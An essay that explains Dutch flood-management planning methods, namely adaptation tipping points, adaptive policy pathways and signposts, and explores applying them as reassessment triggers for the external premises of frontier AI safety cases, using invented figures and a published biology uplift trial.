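# Adaptation tipping points and adaptive policy pathways as models for reassessment triggers in AI safety arguments

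## Where the method comes from, and what an AI safety argument assumes

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways is a method for making long-term plans when future conditions are uncertain. Dutch researchers developed it for flood defence and water supply, and *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents its best-known form. Planners write down the condition under which each policy will stop meeting its objective, watch for that condition, and try to have a replacement working before it arrives. Companies that develop artificial intelligence face a similar problem. The safety policies of some companies include structured arguments that a system is safe, and these arguments rest partly on facts about the outside world that can change after the system's release. It is an open question how much of the method applies to these arguments.

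### The planning problem

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level and two thirds of it is prone to flooding, according to Dutch Water Sector's *CAS2021* (2021), a trade report. The dikes and storm barriers that protect the country stand for decades and are expensive to alter. Over that time, sea level, river flow and land use change at rates that are unknown when construction begins. Klijn, de Bruijn and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Netherlands' Flood Risk Management Policy Under Global Change*, simulated floods up to about 2050 and found that climate change raises flood risk significantly, but economic development raises it more.

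Haasnoot and colleagues describe two ways planners have usually responded to an uncertain future. They draw up the best plan for the single most likely future, often by extending present trends, or they look for a plan that gives acceptable results in most of the futures they can imagine. Either plan is static and will probably fail if the future differs from the ones its makers supposed. People then improvise, which changes the situation again, so today's planners cannot predict later policy either. This predicament is called deep uncertainty, meaning that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of future conditions or how to value the outcomes.

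### From army doctrine to the Rhine delta

Haasnoot and colleagues trace the idea that policies should be provisional to John Dewey, who argued in 1927 for treating policies as experiments. They also cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that when nobody yet understands a technology's side effects, people should make decisions they can correct later.

A usable procedure came from military planning. The US Army's Army 21 exercise planned doctrine up to thirty years ahead by projecting trends into a likely future world. Trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain, and the end of the Cold War made even the near future uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), written for the research institute RAND, therefore starts with the assumptions in an organisation's present plan, which the organisation can identify today. It defines an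 assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies current operations or plans. An assumption counts as important if the organisation would have to change what it does or plans substantially should the assumption prove false.

The procedure has five steps. Planners list the important assumptions, including unwritten ones, and then identify those that a plausible change could overturn within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that its vulnerability is changing. They also define shaping actions, which help the assumption hold (or fail, if its failure would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of someone planning an outdoor dinner who sees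 a morning forecast of rain and may need to move the table inside.

Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost must be unambiguous and "not the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead". Anyone whose signposts concern human adversaries must account for the second requirement, though flood planners could mostly ignore it because nobody falsifies the sea level.

Assumption-Based Planning repairs an existing plan. In 2001, Warren Walker and colleagues went further with Adaptive Policymaking, a procedure for designing a plan that can change. As Haasnoot and colleagues describe it, planners set objectives, assemble a basic plan, strengthen it immediately against foreseeable harms, and then attach signposts. Each signpost has a trigger, the critical value beyond which a response must begin. Most responses are prepared in advance and either protect the plan or adjust it. A reassessment is more drastic.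 Planners reopen the plan itself because the analysis and assumptions critical to its success are clearly no longer valid.

Climate studies tried to tell water managers how long their present policy would last by starting from scenarios and working forward to impacts. When new national climate scenarios appeared in 2006, the Dutch had to update strategic plans that rested on the old ones. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) started from the policies instead. They took current Dutch policies on flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour, and asked how much change each could absorb before it no longer met its objectives. That amount of change is the policy's adaptation tipping point. They then used scenarios to estimate when the tipping point would be reached. This estimated time is the policy's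 sell-by date, and a new scenario changes it without changing the tipping point.

The exercise showed that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there. Policymakers also found it useful to hear uncertainty expressed as how long a strategy would remain effective. The name has caused some confusion, though. As van Ginkel (2020) notes, scientists also speak of tipping points when a small change in climate pushes an ecosystem into a different state that is hard to reverse. A policy reaches an adaptation tipping point when it no longer achieves what people wanted from it, which can happen even if the sea rises smoothly.

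In 2013 Haasnoot and colleagues combined these lines of work. They took signposts, triggers and contingency planning from Adaptive Policymaking, and the idea of a pathway from the work on tipping points. A pathway is a sequence of policies in which each new policy takes over before or when the previous one fails.

In the combined method, planners first state an objective precisely enough to tell success from failure. They determine the tipping point of the current policy and of each alternative, and use scenarios to estimate the sell-by date of each. They arrange the alternatives into pathways, choose what to do now, and take the small steps needed to keep later options available. They then monitor signposts, with triggers set early enough to allow for lead time, which is the time between deciding to change a policy and the new policy working. When a signpost reaches its trigger, they carry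 out the response they have prepared, or reassess the whole plan if the reasoning behind it no longer holds.

Identifying the first policy's limit does not mean that the policy is built to fail, though readers sometimes take it that way. A dike that can keep a town safe up to half a metre of sea-level rise has that limit whether or not anyone writes it down, and writing it down does not weaken the dike. The limit may also never be reached, since a policy that fails in one scenario may last a century in the others.

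It is harder to show that the method produces better decisions. Dewar and colleagues admitted that no short-term test can prove the worth of a planning method, and that following a plan over time can't prove it either without a competing plan running alongside. Haasnoot and colleagues repeat the point. Their own evidence came from applying the approach on paper to a real decision about the Rhine delta, and they concluded only that it deserved further testing and use.

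### What a safety case takes for granted

The method might apply to safety cases, which have a separate history. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines a safety case as a report that sets out an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. The British nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries with dangerous equipment followed. Since 2024 researchers have been adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

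Here is a very small one, with invented figures, about a model that a company wants to offer online:

1. Claim about the model: expert testers needed at least 200 hours of work to get past its safeguards.
2. External premise: attackers cannot obtain a tool that does this work much faster than the testers did.
3. External premise: attackers who would use the model for serious harm will not spend 200 hours of expert work on it.
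4. Conclusion: as far as this kind of misuse goes, the model is safe enough to offer online.

An AI system's safety case depends on external premises, which are statements about the world outside the system. In the dike example, the dike's strength corresponds to the claim about the model, and the sea level corresponds to the external premises.

Suppose that a year later another developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and somebody uses it to automate the search for ways past safeguards. Work that took 200 hours now takes five. The company's model hasn't changed, the claim about it is still an accurate record of what the testers did, and the conclusion still follows from the premises. But the premise about tools is now false, so the argument is unsound. Withdrawing the open-weight model wouldn't make the premise true again, because people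 will already have copies.

The conclusion may still be true, perhaps because no attacker is interested or because some other safeguard catches those who are. But the company has lost its stated reason for believing the conclusion, and that is enough to call for a reassessment.

This differs from discovering that the testers overlooked an easy way past the safeguards. In that case the company was wrong from the start about how hard its safeguards were to defeat, and better testing might have shown it. But no testing of the model would have revealed that the premise about tools was going to fail. The two problems are easy to confuse when the argument is loosely worded. "The safeguards are strong enough" means strong enough against what attackers can currently do, so it includes an unstated premise about the outside world, even though it looks like a claim about the model. Dewar and colleagues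 observed that organisations rarely make explicit the assumptions their plans depend on, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI developers to be different.

Feakins and colleagues think that current practice does too little to allow for this. In older safety-critical industries, engineers maintain the safety case from the beginning of development until they retire the system. Much of the work on frontier AI, they argue, centres on the decision to deploy, and one influential framework applies the safety case to a particular "deployment window". They acknowledge that the literature also mentions monitoring after release, but find the treatment thin. A window with an end date would at least require someone to argue the case again when it closed. However, an external premise can fail before then, and the end date is only as reliable as the forecast used to set it.

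### Earlier proposals for arguments and rules that change

Safety engineers outside frontier AI have worked for some years on dynamic safety cases, in which measurements taken during operation affect the argument. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, review and extend this work. Their example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously. A neural network estimates its position on the runway from camera data, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. They attach indicators to the parts of the safety case, including its claims and assumptions. An indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an amount of exposure, for instance no more than one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations.

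They worry most about "practical drift". Operators might tolerate wider deviations from the centreline than the safety case allows in order to get more aircraft through in good weather. Nothing goes wrong, so nobody regards this as a violation, and the system runs at a higher risk than anyone approved. An external premise can also fail unnoticed, so a record without incidents is weak evidence that it still holds.

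In their aviation work, Denney and Pai concentrate on measuring how far the risk has moved. They give less attention to the changes that should follow, and they offer no counterpart to the flood planners' prepared replacement. Their example also depends on counting events. Aircraft taxi all the time, and one veering off the runway is hard to miss, whereas serious misuse of an AI model would be rare and the people responsible would try to hide it. For the four-line argument above, it would be more sensible to monitor the external premises directly, by checking regularly what tools attackers can get, than to wait for a count of successful attacks.

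Writers on AI governance have often called for adaptive rules, mostly in general terms. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) borrows from agile software development and describes governance that is ideally fast, flexible, responsive and iterative. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence policy issues for Aotearoa New Zealand* urges New Zealand's government to adopt adaptive policymaking. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) comes closer to a mechanism. It recommends that policymakers build revision and rollback into a policy from the outset and order their interventions carefully, because early ones can lock systems into a course that is hard to correct with later regulation. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, combines monitoring of AI capabilities with conditional controls for public institutions.

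Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, come closest to identifying what is missing. They borrow explicitly from climate policy and describe AI regulation as a case of deep uncertainty, in which it may be too late to intervene by the time people understand what a system can do. They examine four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four can change, but none specifies what information would prompt a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before it added a system to the high-risk list in its AI Act. President Trump revoked one of the four, the American executive order of 2023, in January 2025. Company frameworks can be just as vague. One developer promised new risk assessments when, for instance, "technology matures", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*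 (2025) advised it to define its thresholds.

Kolt and colleagues do not consider the gap necessarily a defect. They argue that rules that try to anticipate every contingency have inherent limits in a complex system, and that open-ended standards can accommodate unforeseen developments. This is a fair objection to rules that list possible futures, but it is much weaker against tipping points. The writer of a safety case does not have to foresee how the premise about tools will fail. She only has to state what would count as failure, and she has already committed herself to the premise by using it. The general provision for reassessment, itself an open-ended standard, still covers developments that bear on no listed premise.

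No published work appears to apply adaptation tipping points or policy pathways to an AI safety case, so any such use rests for now on analogy. Two proposals on the internet forum LessWrong come closest. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a sketch its author calls very rough and preliminary, recommends the wider family of methods for deep uncertainty, together with simulations of how governments, companies and users interact. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Think tanks would test their strategies against tens of thousands of computer-generated scenarios, watch dashboards of signposts, and know within a day of a signal how to respond. Its author is not aware of anyone who does this for AI governance, and warns that where everyone involved has reason to keep information secret for as long as possible, a signpost may give its signal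 only when it is already time to act, leaving virtually no time to prepare.

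## Tipping points: stating in advance when a policy stops working

To find a policy's tipping point, planners need a measurable objective and a way to put the policy under increasing pressure. *Werken met knikpunten en adaptatiepaden* ("Working with tipping points and adaptation pathways"; Jeuken and te Linde, 2011) explains the procedure to Dutch officials and consultants. Sewers are among its simplest examples.

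### The procedure

Suppose a town wants its streets to stay dry in heavy rain. That objective is too loose to test, so the planners choose an indicator, a quantity that measures the problem, and a threshold, the value of the indicator at which the policy has failed. Here the indicator is how often water stands in the street, and the threshold is once in two years. The planners then use a computer model of the sewers to simulate the heaviest showers getting heavier, step by step, until the streets flood more often than the threshold allows. The rainfall at which this happens is the tipping point, and finding it doesn't require predicting the climate.

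Planners then use climate scenarios to estimate when such rainfall could arrive. The most extreme plausible scenario gives the earliest date and the most moderate one gives the latest, so the sell-by date is a range. Haasnoot and colleagues ask only that it be roughly right. In their example, a policy reaches its tipping point within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Planners can then repeat the exercise with an improved policy to see how much the improvement delays the tipping point.

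Studies that start from climate scenarios work in the opposite direction. They begin with projections of population and economic growth, use global and regional climate models, and end with effects on rivers and groundwater. They go out of date when their scenarios do. Jeuken and te Linde also object that officials can't get direct answers from the results to questions such as whether they will miss a target or are about to pay for something that turns out to be unnecessary. For example, a forecast that a river will carry a fifth less water in summer is of little use to a water manager who doesn't know how large a drop she can cope with.

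Jeuken and te Linde want the indicator to describe the problem and leave the solution open. "Available sewer capacity" is a bad indicator because it implies that the remedy is more capacity, so planners who use it will never consider green roofs, which also keep water off the street. Homeowners should also understand the indicator as well as engineers do, since both have to agree on what is acceptable. Sometimes the threshold needs a duration too, because one bad year may be chance. They reproduce a simulation of shipping on an imaginary river, in which a policy fails only when shipping is halted for more than 2% of the year, four years in a row.

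Sewers are an easy case because one variable, the size of the heaviest showers, causes most of the damage. The fresh water supply of the western Netherlands depends on sea level, rainfall and evaporation together, and raising each one independently makes no sense. Jeuken and te Linde advise planners to interpolate between the official climate scenarios, or extrapolate beyond them, until the policy fails. In such cases the scenarios help define the tipping point as well as its date, so the procedure is less independent of climate science than it is for sewers.

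### The conditions the Dutch found

Kwadijk and colleagues could rank the threat to fresh water ahead of the threat to flood safety because they had asked the same question about each policy. Jeuken and te Linde make this kind of comparison for the area around Rotterdam. Their chart places seven tipping points along one scale of sea-level rise, including the points at which river water at the Gouda inlet becomes too salty, extra sand no longer keeps up with coastal erosion, and power stations run short of cooling water. A single structure can have several tipping points because people want several things from it. The Maeslant barrier, which closes off Rotterdam's shipping channel during storms, has one where the sea exceeds its design criteria and another where it closes too often for shipping.

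*Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026) gives the most recent national figures. It is the letter of 19 June 2026 in which the Dutch water minister told parliament that the six-year Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme had finished. Researchers in the programme tested the country's main water system against sea level rises of half a metre to five metres. Several of the conditions concern drainage. The Dutch let surplus river and rain water run out to sea through sluices at low tide, which works only while the water inside is higher than the sea.

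| Sea-level rise | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Drainage at IJmuiden, on the coast west of Amsterdam, relies on pumps |
| above 0.5 m | The sea adds to a fresh water shortage that drought and low rivers mainly cause until then |
| 0.6 m | The present storm surge barriers close more often, which affects shipping and tidal nature |
| 0.8 to 1.0 m | Drainage at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer lake, relies on pumps |
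| 1.5 m | Drainage at the Krammer locks, in the south-western delta, relies on pumps |
| about 2.5 m | Drainage at Bath, also in the south-west, relies on pumps |
| at least 3 m | The present approach to flood safety and coastal maintenance can still technically cope |

Kwadijk and colleagues found the same order sixteen years earlier. The minister expects that local measures can limit salt intrusion, though not to its present level, and that farmers and other land users will have to adapt. He sees no need yet to decide on changing the flood-safety strategy in response to sea level rise. Even the replacement of the Maeslant barrier, planned for between 2070 and 2100, depends on the barrier's age, not on sea level.

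The 3 m figure describes only what is technically possible. Jeuken and te Linde distinguish technical tipping points, where continuing a policy becomes physically impossible or takes too much space, from financial ones, where it becomes too expensive, and societal ones, where its side effects become unacceptable. They add that a rich country is seldom forced to abandon a policy, and that the limit usually depends on how much effort people are willing to make. According to the letter, 60% of the main flood defences, more than 2,100 km, must be higher and wider at 1 m of rise than in 2050. The Dutch might decide that this costs too much money or takes too much land long before the sea has risen 3 m. A briefing note for the minister from the same Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026) calls the approach robust to 3 m and probably to 5 m, but only if there are enough materials, space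 and money. Nobody has a comparable figure for the sea-level rise at which that condition would no longer be met.

### Why new emission scenarios change only the dates

While the minister was preparing his letter, the Dutch press and parliament were discussing a revision of the emission scenarios behind climate projections that drops the highest scenario. The minister said the revision did not make the six-year programme on sea-level rise out of date, because the researchers had worked with fixed water levels, regardless of when the sea would reach them. They chose this method in 2019, knowing that climate scenarios are regularly updated.

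If the sea rose steadily by 10 mm a year, it would take a century to rise by a metre. At 5 mm a year, it would take two centuries. Replacing the faster forecast with the slower one makes the sell-by date of every policy that fails at one metre a hundred years later, but those policies still fail at one metre. The programme used the Dutch weather institute's scenarios only to estimate the period in which the sea might reach each level. Separate reports deal with pathways and the timing of decisions, according to *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026), the advice of ENW, a network of flood-safety experts. The minister also warned against relaxing, because the sea will go on rising even with lower emissions, and a slower rise mainly gives the country a better chance of keeping up.

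However, a tipping point depends partly on human decisions. In Witteveen+Bos' *Verkenning tijdelijke pompcapaciteit Gemaal IJmuiden* (2025), engineers studied temporary pumps at IJmuiden because less water was draining through the sluices each year. The reasons were sea level rise and a new way of withdrawing water that lowers the water level in the canal on the inland side. Since drainage depends on the difference between the two levels, lowering the canal level has much the same effect as raising the sea. A figure such as 0.4 m therefore holds only for a particular way of managing the inland water, and a decision about the canal can change it even though new emission scenarios don't.

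The minister's claim is also more convincing for flood safety and drainage than for fresh water. Up to half a metre of sea level rise, freshwater shortages come mainly from dry weather and low rivers, which a scale of sea levels leaves out. A tipping point for fresh water therefore also requires an assumption about future river flow, which revised climate scenarios could change.

### An external premise with a natural scale

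The same procedure can be tried on the external premises of an AI safety case. The small safety case of the previous section, in which testers needed 200 hours to get past a model's safeguards, has two: attackers have no much faster tool, and they will not spend 200 hours on the work. (The figures are again invented.)

Hours of work measure how much a tool helps, so the indicator for the premise about tools is the time that expert testers need to get past the safeguards with the best tools anyone can obtain. The threshold is harder to set, because "much faster" doesn't specify a number and the statement about attackers covers only what they will do at 200 hours. If a new tool cut the work to 190 hours, the company would have no stated reason to think that attackers would refuse to work for 190 hours.

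So the writer of the safety case has to find out how many hours of work would deter attackers. Suppose the evidence supports 40. She can then replace "attackers cannot obtain a tool that does this work much faster" with a tipping point: the premise fails when testers with the best obtainable tools get past the safeguards in less than 40 hours. If she can't support any figure, she has learned before the model goes on sale that the statement about attackers was a guess.

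She can also raise the pressure, as the sewer engineers did with their showers, by giving testers better tools than the public has and recording how far the hours fall. A forecast then supplies the sell-by date. If better tools halve the work at regular intervals, the time left is

halving time × log₂(200 / 40) ≈ 2.3 × halving time.

If the figure halves every four months, the premise lasts about nine months. If it halves once a year, the premise lasts about 28 months. A company that revises its forecast changes these dates but not the 40-hour threshold. The formula assumes smooth progress, but one published tool could cut the figure from 200 hours to five hours in a day. Sea level doesn't change that abruptly, so the date is much less reliable here than for a dike, though the 40-hour threshold is as useful as before.

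### A premise without a natural scale

Some premises concern things that have no obvious unit of measurement. A safety case for a general-purpose model might include the premise that AI assistance does not give untrained people the practical skill for dangerous laboratory work. Whether this is true depends on the outside world as well as the model, because people may become more skilled at getting help from the model even if it stays the same.

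Laboratory skill has no standard unit, so researchers have to construct a measure of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. All had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Three of the tasks (growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus) formed a core sequence that modelled building a virus from its genetic code. Each had a definite test of success. For growing cells, participants had to transfer a culture three times in a row with more than 85% of the cells alive.

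Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak support for the premise, because so few people succeeded that the trial could not measure the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI users succeeding about a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

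A trial like this tests whether AI makes a difference, but the writer of the safety case has to decide how large a difference would count against the premise. If she waits until the results are in, she can pick the indicator that suits her. In this trial, people with AI did slightly worse than the others on completing the sequence but better on progress through the steps. Hong and colleagues guarded against choosing an indicator afterwards by registering completion of the core sequence as their main outcome in advance. A safety case would also need to set its indicator in advance, along with a threshold. For example, it could state that the premise fails if novices with AI complete the sequence more than twice as often as novices without it.

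Flood planners can simulate three metres of sea-level rise today, but nobody can run a trial with an AI model that doesn't exist yet. A rough substitute would be to let some participants consult a patient human expert by text message. If even they rarely succeeded, the premise would have some margin against better models. If they often succeeded, a future model that gave equally good advice might be enough to make the premise false. Either result would be more informative about the premise's limits than another trial with current models.

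### A premise about acceptable risk

Other premises depend on what people will tolerate. A developer may accept that its safeguards will miss some attempts at fraud, and argue that the remaining fraud is tolerable given the model's benefits. It can count the cases or the money lost, but it can't determine by testing how much fraud is acceptable.

Flood planners also need to know how much risk is acceptable, and Dutch law settles part of this for them. Haasnoot and colleagues explain that each area behind dikes has a legal standard, such as a 1 in 1,250 chance per year that the water reaches a critical level, based largely on the area's population and economic activity. Engineers can therefore work out when the dikes will no longer meet the standard without having to decide how safe the inhabitants should be. A safety case writer who has no such standard to use must state one and say on whose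 authority.

A premise of this kind can fail because the fraud increases or because people become less tolerant of it, perhaps after one notorious case. The developer would need to monitor both. For Haasnoot and colleagues, the things to monitor likewise include both changes in the water itself and changes in the flood and drought risk that society accepts.

The standard can also be relaxed, which can greatly extend a policy's sell-by date. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that the existing fresh water policy for the area around the IJsselmeer would last about 30 years. Newer model results suggested that this estimate matched a target of one shortage in a hundred years, and that the policy might last about 50 years with a target of one in ten. The more lenient target might add about twenty years without any construction. Jeuken and te Linde accept that changing the standard can itself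 count as a policy measure, and sometimes it is a sensible one. But for an AI developer whose premise is about to fail, accepting more risk will usually be cheaper than improving the safeguards, so the developer should have to reopen the safety case and give its reasons before relaxing the standard.

### Vague and disputed objectives

All of this depends on somebody naming a threshold, which people often avoid. Haasnoot and colleagues concede that a policy can only be judged against quantitative targets and that policymakers sometimes choose to keep their targets vague. Jeuken and te Linde report that disputes over thresholds can end with nobody defining one. A vague target allows people who disagree to support the same policy, and it spares them the embarrassment of missing a precise one. An AI company also has to worry that regulators or courts will hold it to any number it publishes.

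Haasnoot and colleagues recommend trying several versions of the target and seeing what difference they make. The biology trial shows how this might work. Suppose three people disagree about how much more often novices with AI can succeed before the premise fails. The first sets the limit at 1.25 times as often, the second at twice as often and the third at three times as often. For the first, the premise is already in doubt, because the pooled estimate is 1.4. For the second, the trial is inconclusive, because the estimates are below 2 but the ranges around them extend above it. The third can regard the premise as supported for these tasks and models, because both ranges end at about 2.6. Without agreeing on a limit, they can learn that their disagreement matters here and that a larger trial might settle the question for the second person. If the ranges had ended at 1.1, the premise would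 have been supported under all three limits, and they wouldn't have needed to resolve their disagreement.

Jeuken and te Linde give a different reply: the dispute is useful because it forces people to think about what they find acceptable. This is true, but it suits public planning better than a company's safety case. The farmers, shippers and residents who would suffer from a lenient water standard can take part in the discussion. Most of the people who would be harmed by a misused AI model have no part in the developer's discussions, and a dispute among its employees may not represent them. Trying several thresholds helps with this too, because if a company publishes its results against each one, outsiders can apply their own.

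Some critics told Jeuken and te Linde that the method encourages people to do nothing until they have to. A developer that sets a precise threshold of 40 hours might likewise feel free to let its safeguards weaken to 41. Jeuken and te Linde answer that the analysis is one aid among several, and that people who know a limit in advance are better able to act early. Whether they act early depends on having an alternative ready.

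## Pathways: preparing the replacement policies

A planner who knows when a policy will fail still needs a replacement. The replacement will have its own tipping point, so she also has to consider what could follow it and whether choosing it now would rule out something better later. Flood planners work this out on a pathways map, which looks like a metro map. Each line represents a policy and runs from left to right through time until the policy reaches its tipping point. Stations mark where planners can switch to another policy.

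### Building the map

*Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas* (Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2012) presents such maps for the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta. In dry periods, the Waas is too shallow for the 6,000-ton ships that use it. The alternatives are medium-sized ships of 3,000 tons, small ships of 300 tons, small-scale dredging and large-scale dredging.

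To find out how long each policy would last, they took three climate scenarios, one of them without climate change, and simulated ten different 100-year weather sequences for each. They needed several sequences because a run of dry years can come early or late by chance in the same climate. They then used a simplified computer model to simulate the river year by year in all 30 futures. Applying the four-year rule for halted shipping described earlier gave each policy one sell-by date per future, and the map shows the median of the 30 dates.

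Large ships miss the target after four years, and medium-sized ships last barely longer. Small ships and large-scale dredging meet the target for a century in every future. Small-scale dredging meets it for a century in the milder scenarios but fails after 77 to 86 years in the most extreme one. A planner who wanted a single policy that works in every future would reject small-scale dredging, but it looks attractive on the map because it costs about a tenth as much as large-scale dredging and planners can switch from it to any of the alternatives at no extra cost. They would need to switch only in the most extreme scenario.

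Flood protection on the Waas offers more options and so more sequences. Analysts remove the illogical ones, such as putting houses on mounds and later replacing them with floating houses. Some policies last longer in combination. Raising the dikes to withstand a one-in-500-year river flow is enough for 57 years in the median future, and adding floating houses at that point extends this almost to the end of the century. Analysts therefore have to simulate whole sequences, because they can't tell from the sell-by dates of single policies how well those policies work together.

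Every route on the finished map meets the main objective, so the choice between routes depends on costs and side effects, which planners list on a scorecard. It also depends on what people will tolerate. Haasnoot and colleagues varied the acceptable flood damage from half to twice the standard figure, and this changed the sell-by dates of the flood policies more than the choice of climate scenario did.

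### The IJsselmeer

The 2013 article that introduced Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways applies the map to a real lake. The IJsselmeer is one of the two main freshwater reservoirs of the lower Rhine delta, and in dry periods large parts of the Netherlands draw on it. As the climate changes, the Dutch will have to store more water in the lake or use less of it. Haasnoot and colleagues compared ten actions for doing so, including these seven:

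| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost | Effect on nature and shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the current plan with flexible water levels | 2030–2040 | Minor or none | None or minor |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m within existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | Minor or none | Mixed for nature |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Low | None or minor |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring and adapt infrastructure | 2070–2090 | Low | Harms both |
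| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring and adapt infrastructure | After 2100 | Medium | Greatly harms both |
| Change to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Medium | None or minor |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | Low | Good for nature |

One pathway takes the four lake-level actions in order. Planners begin with flexible levels, which suffice until between 2030 and 2040. By then the lake must be able to rise by 0.1 m, which is enough until 2050–2060. A rise of 0.6 m is enough until 2070–2090, and a rise of 1.1 m is enough beyond 2100. The 1.1 m rise, which does the most harm to nature and shipping, can therefore wait until at least 2070, and under a mild scenario it may never be necessary. Haasnoot and colleagues call it illogical to start with one of the large actions, because it may prove unnecessary and will still be available later.

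The order of these actions is more credible than their dates. A higher lake holds more water in any climate, but the dates come from expert judgement, earlier studies and preliminary model results for 2050 and 2100, with linear interpolation between the present and those years. The Waas model could simulate many futures, but no model of the lower Rhine delta was fast enough to do so. There were no model results at all for the actions that reduce demand, and the regional water boards helped to estimate their effects. The article's dates are also slightly inconsistent. Its table gives 2030–2040 for the improved plan, while its text adds about ten years to the current plan's 30 years, which would be nearer 2050. Haasnoot and colleagues describe the whole case as illustrative and say they made many simplifying assumptions.

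The scorecard also needs to be read with care, because it compares actions only by their cost and their effects on flood safety, fresh water, nature and shipping. Turning farmland over to nature or towns seems the best choice in the table, since it lasts past 2100, costs little and is good for nature. But the scorecard leaves out the farmers, who must give up their land or move.

Haasnoot and colleagues imagine three groups whose values lead them to prefer different routes. One trusts the government to control nature and prefers to manage the lake's level. Another puts the environment and equality first and would rather change crops and land use. The third has faith in markets and technology and favours efficient water use and hardier crops. All three could accept more efficient water use as the next step, perhaps followed by the 0.1 m rise in the lake's level, so they can begin together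 without settling what the country should do in 2080.

### Lock-in

A decision creates lock-in when it removes later options or makes them too expensive to use. The IJsselmeer drains into the Wadden Sea by gravity, which will become harder as the sea rises. The government could let the lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes around it, or keep the lake at its present level and pump the water out. If it chooses pumps, it rules out every freshwater action that involves raising the lake. An official thinking only about floods could therefore rule out the longest-lasting pathway for the water supply.

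Lock-in can also develop while planners do nothing. On the Waas, one flood policy is to dig side channels that give the river more room. If towns expand onto the land needed for them first, the policy is no longer possible, and eventually no options may remain. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest digging the channels before raising the dikes, or at least reserving the land.

Planners therefore take some actions now only to keep later ones possible. Around the IJsselmeer, the government could restrict building outside the dikes to structures that can cope with a higher lake. When a sluice wears out, engineers can design its replacement for a wider range of water levels. The government can also pay for research into crops that tolerate salt or drought. Each of these actions costs money now, and some of that money will be wasted because the country will never use every option it preserves. That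 is a reason to preserve options only on several promising routes.

Established policies and institutions can also cause lock-in. *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* asks why Dutch coastal policy has not considered more extreme sea level rise, despite scientific evidence that the present approach does not suit the long term. The Dutch water minister's 2026 letter was more favourable to the present approach, but only on technical feasibility. *Unpacking adaptation lock-ins* (2026) argues more generally that lock-ins help explain why societies keep adapting too little, and that identifying them can help people undo them deliberately. If so, mapping alternatives does not ensure that anyone will switch to them.

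### Four responses to a trigger

Many disturbances need a smaller response than a change of policy. Adaptive Policymaking distinguishes four possible responses to a trigger.

- A defensive action protects the plan and leaves it unchanged. If farmers misunderstood the flexible lake level and opposed it, the government could explain it better.
- A corrective action adjusts the plan. A higher lake would drown shallow waters that many species need, so engineers could build new shallows and islands.
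- A capitalising action takes advantage of an opportunity. When a dam needs maintenance anyway, engineers can adapt it to future water levels at the same time.
- A reassessment, the drastic response described earlier, reopens the plan itself.

Haasnoot and colleagues include defensive, corrective and capitalising actions in the contingency planning of their combined method, but not reassessment. A safety case needs reassessment restored to that list. Suppose a company's argument assumes that no outsider can get past a particular safeguard, and somebody does. The company might take corrective action by repairing the weakness within an hour, and the model may then be safe again. But the argument still contains a false premise, and until someone examines why it proved false, the company has little reason to think the repaired safeguard will hold. The company should carry out the prepared response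 at once and reassess the argument afterwards.

### Searching for pathways by computer

The number of possible pathways grows quickly. Ten actions can form 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences of three, and testing each in 30 futures takes 21,600 simulations, each covering a century. Combining actions or varying the triggers for switching between them adds more.

An evolutionary algorithm can find good sequences without testing every possible one. It starts with random sequences and simulates each in many futures. It keeps those that no other sequence beats on every objective, makes new ones by altering and recombining them, and repeats the process. People still have to choose among the resulting sequences, some of which are cheaper and others safer.

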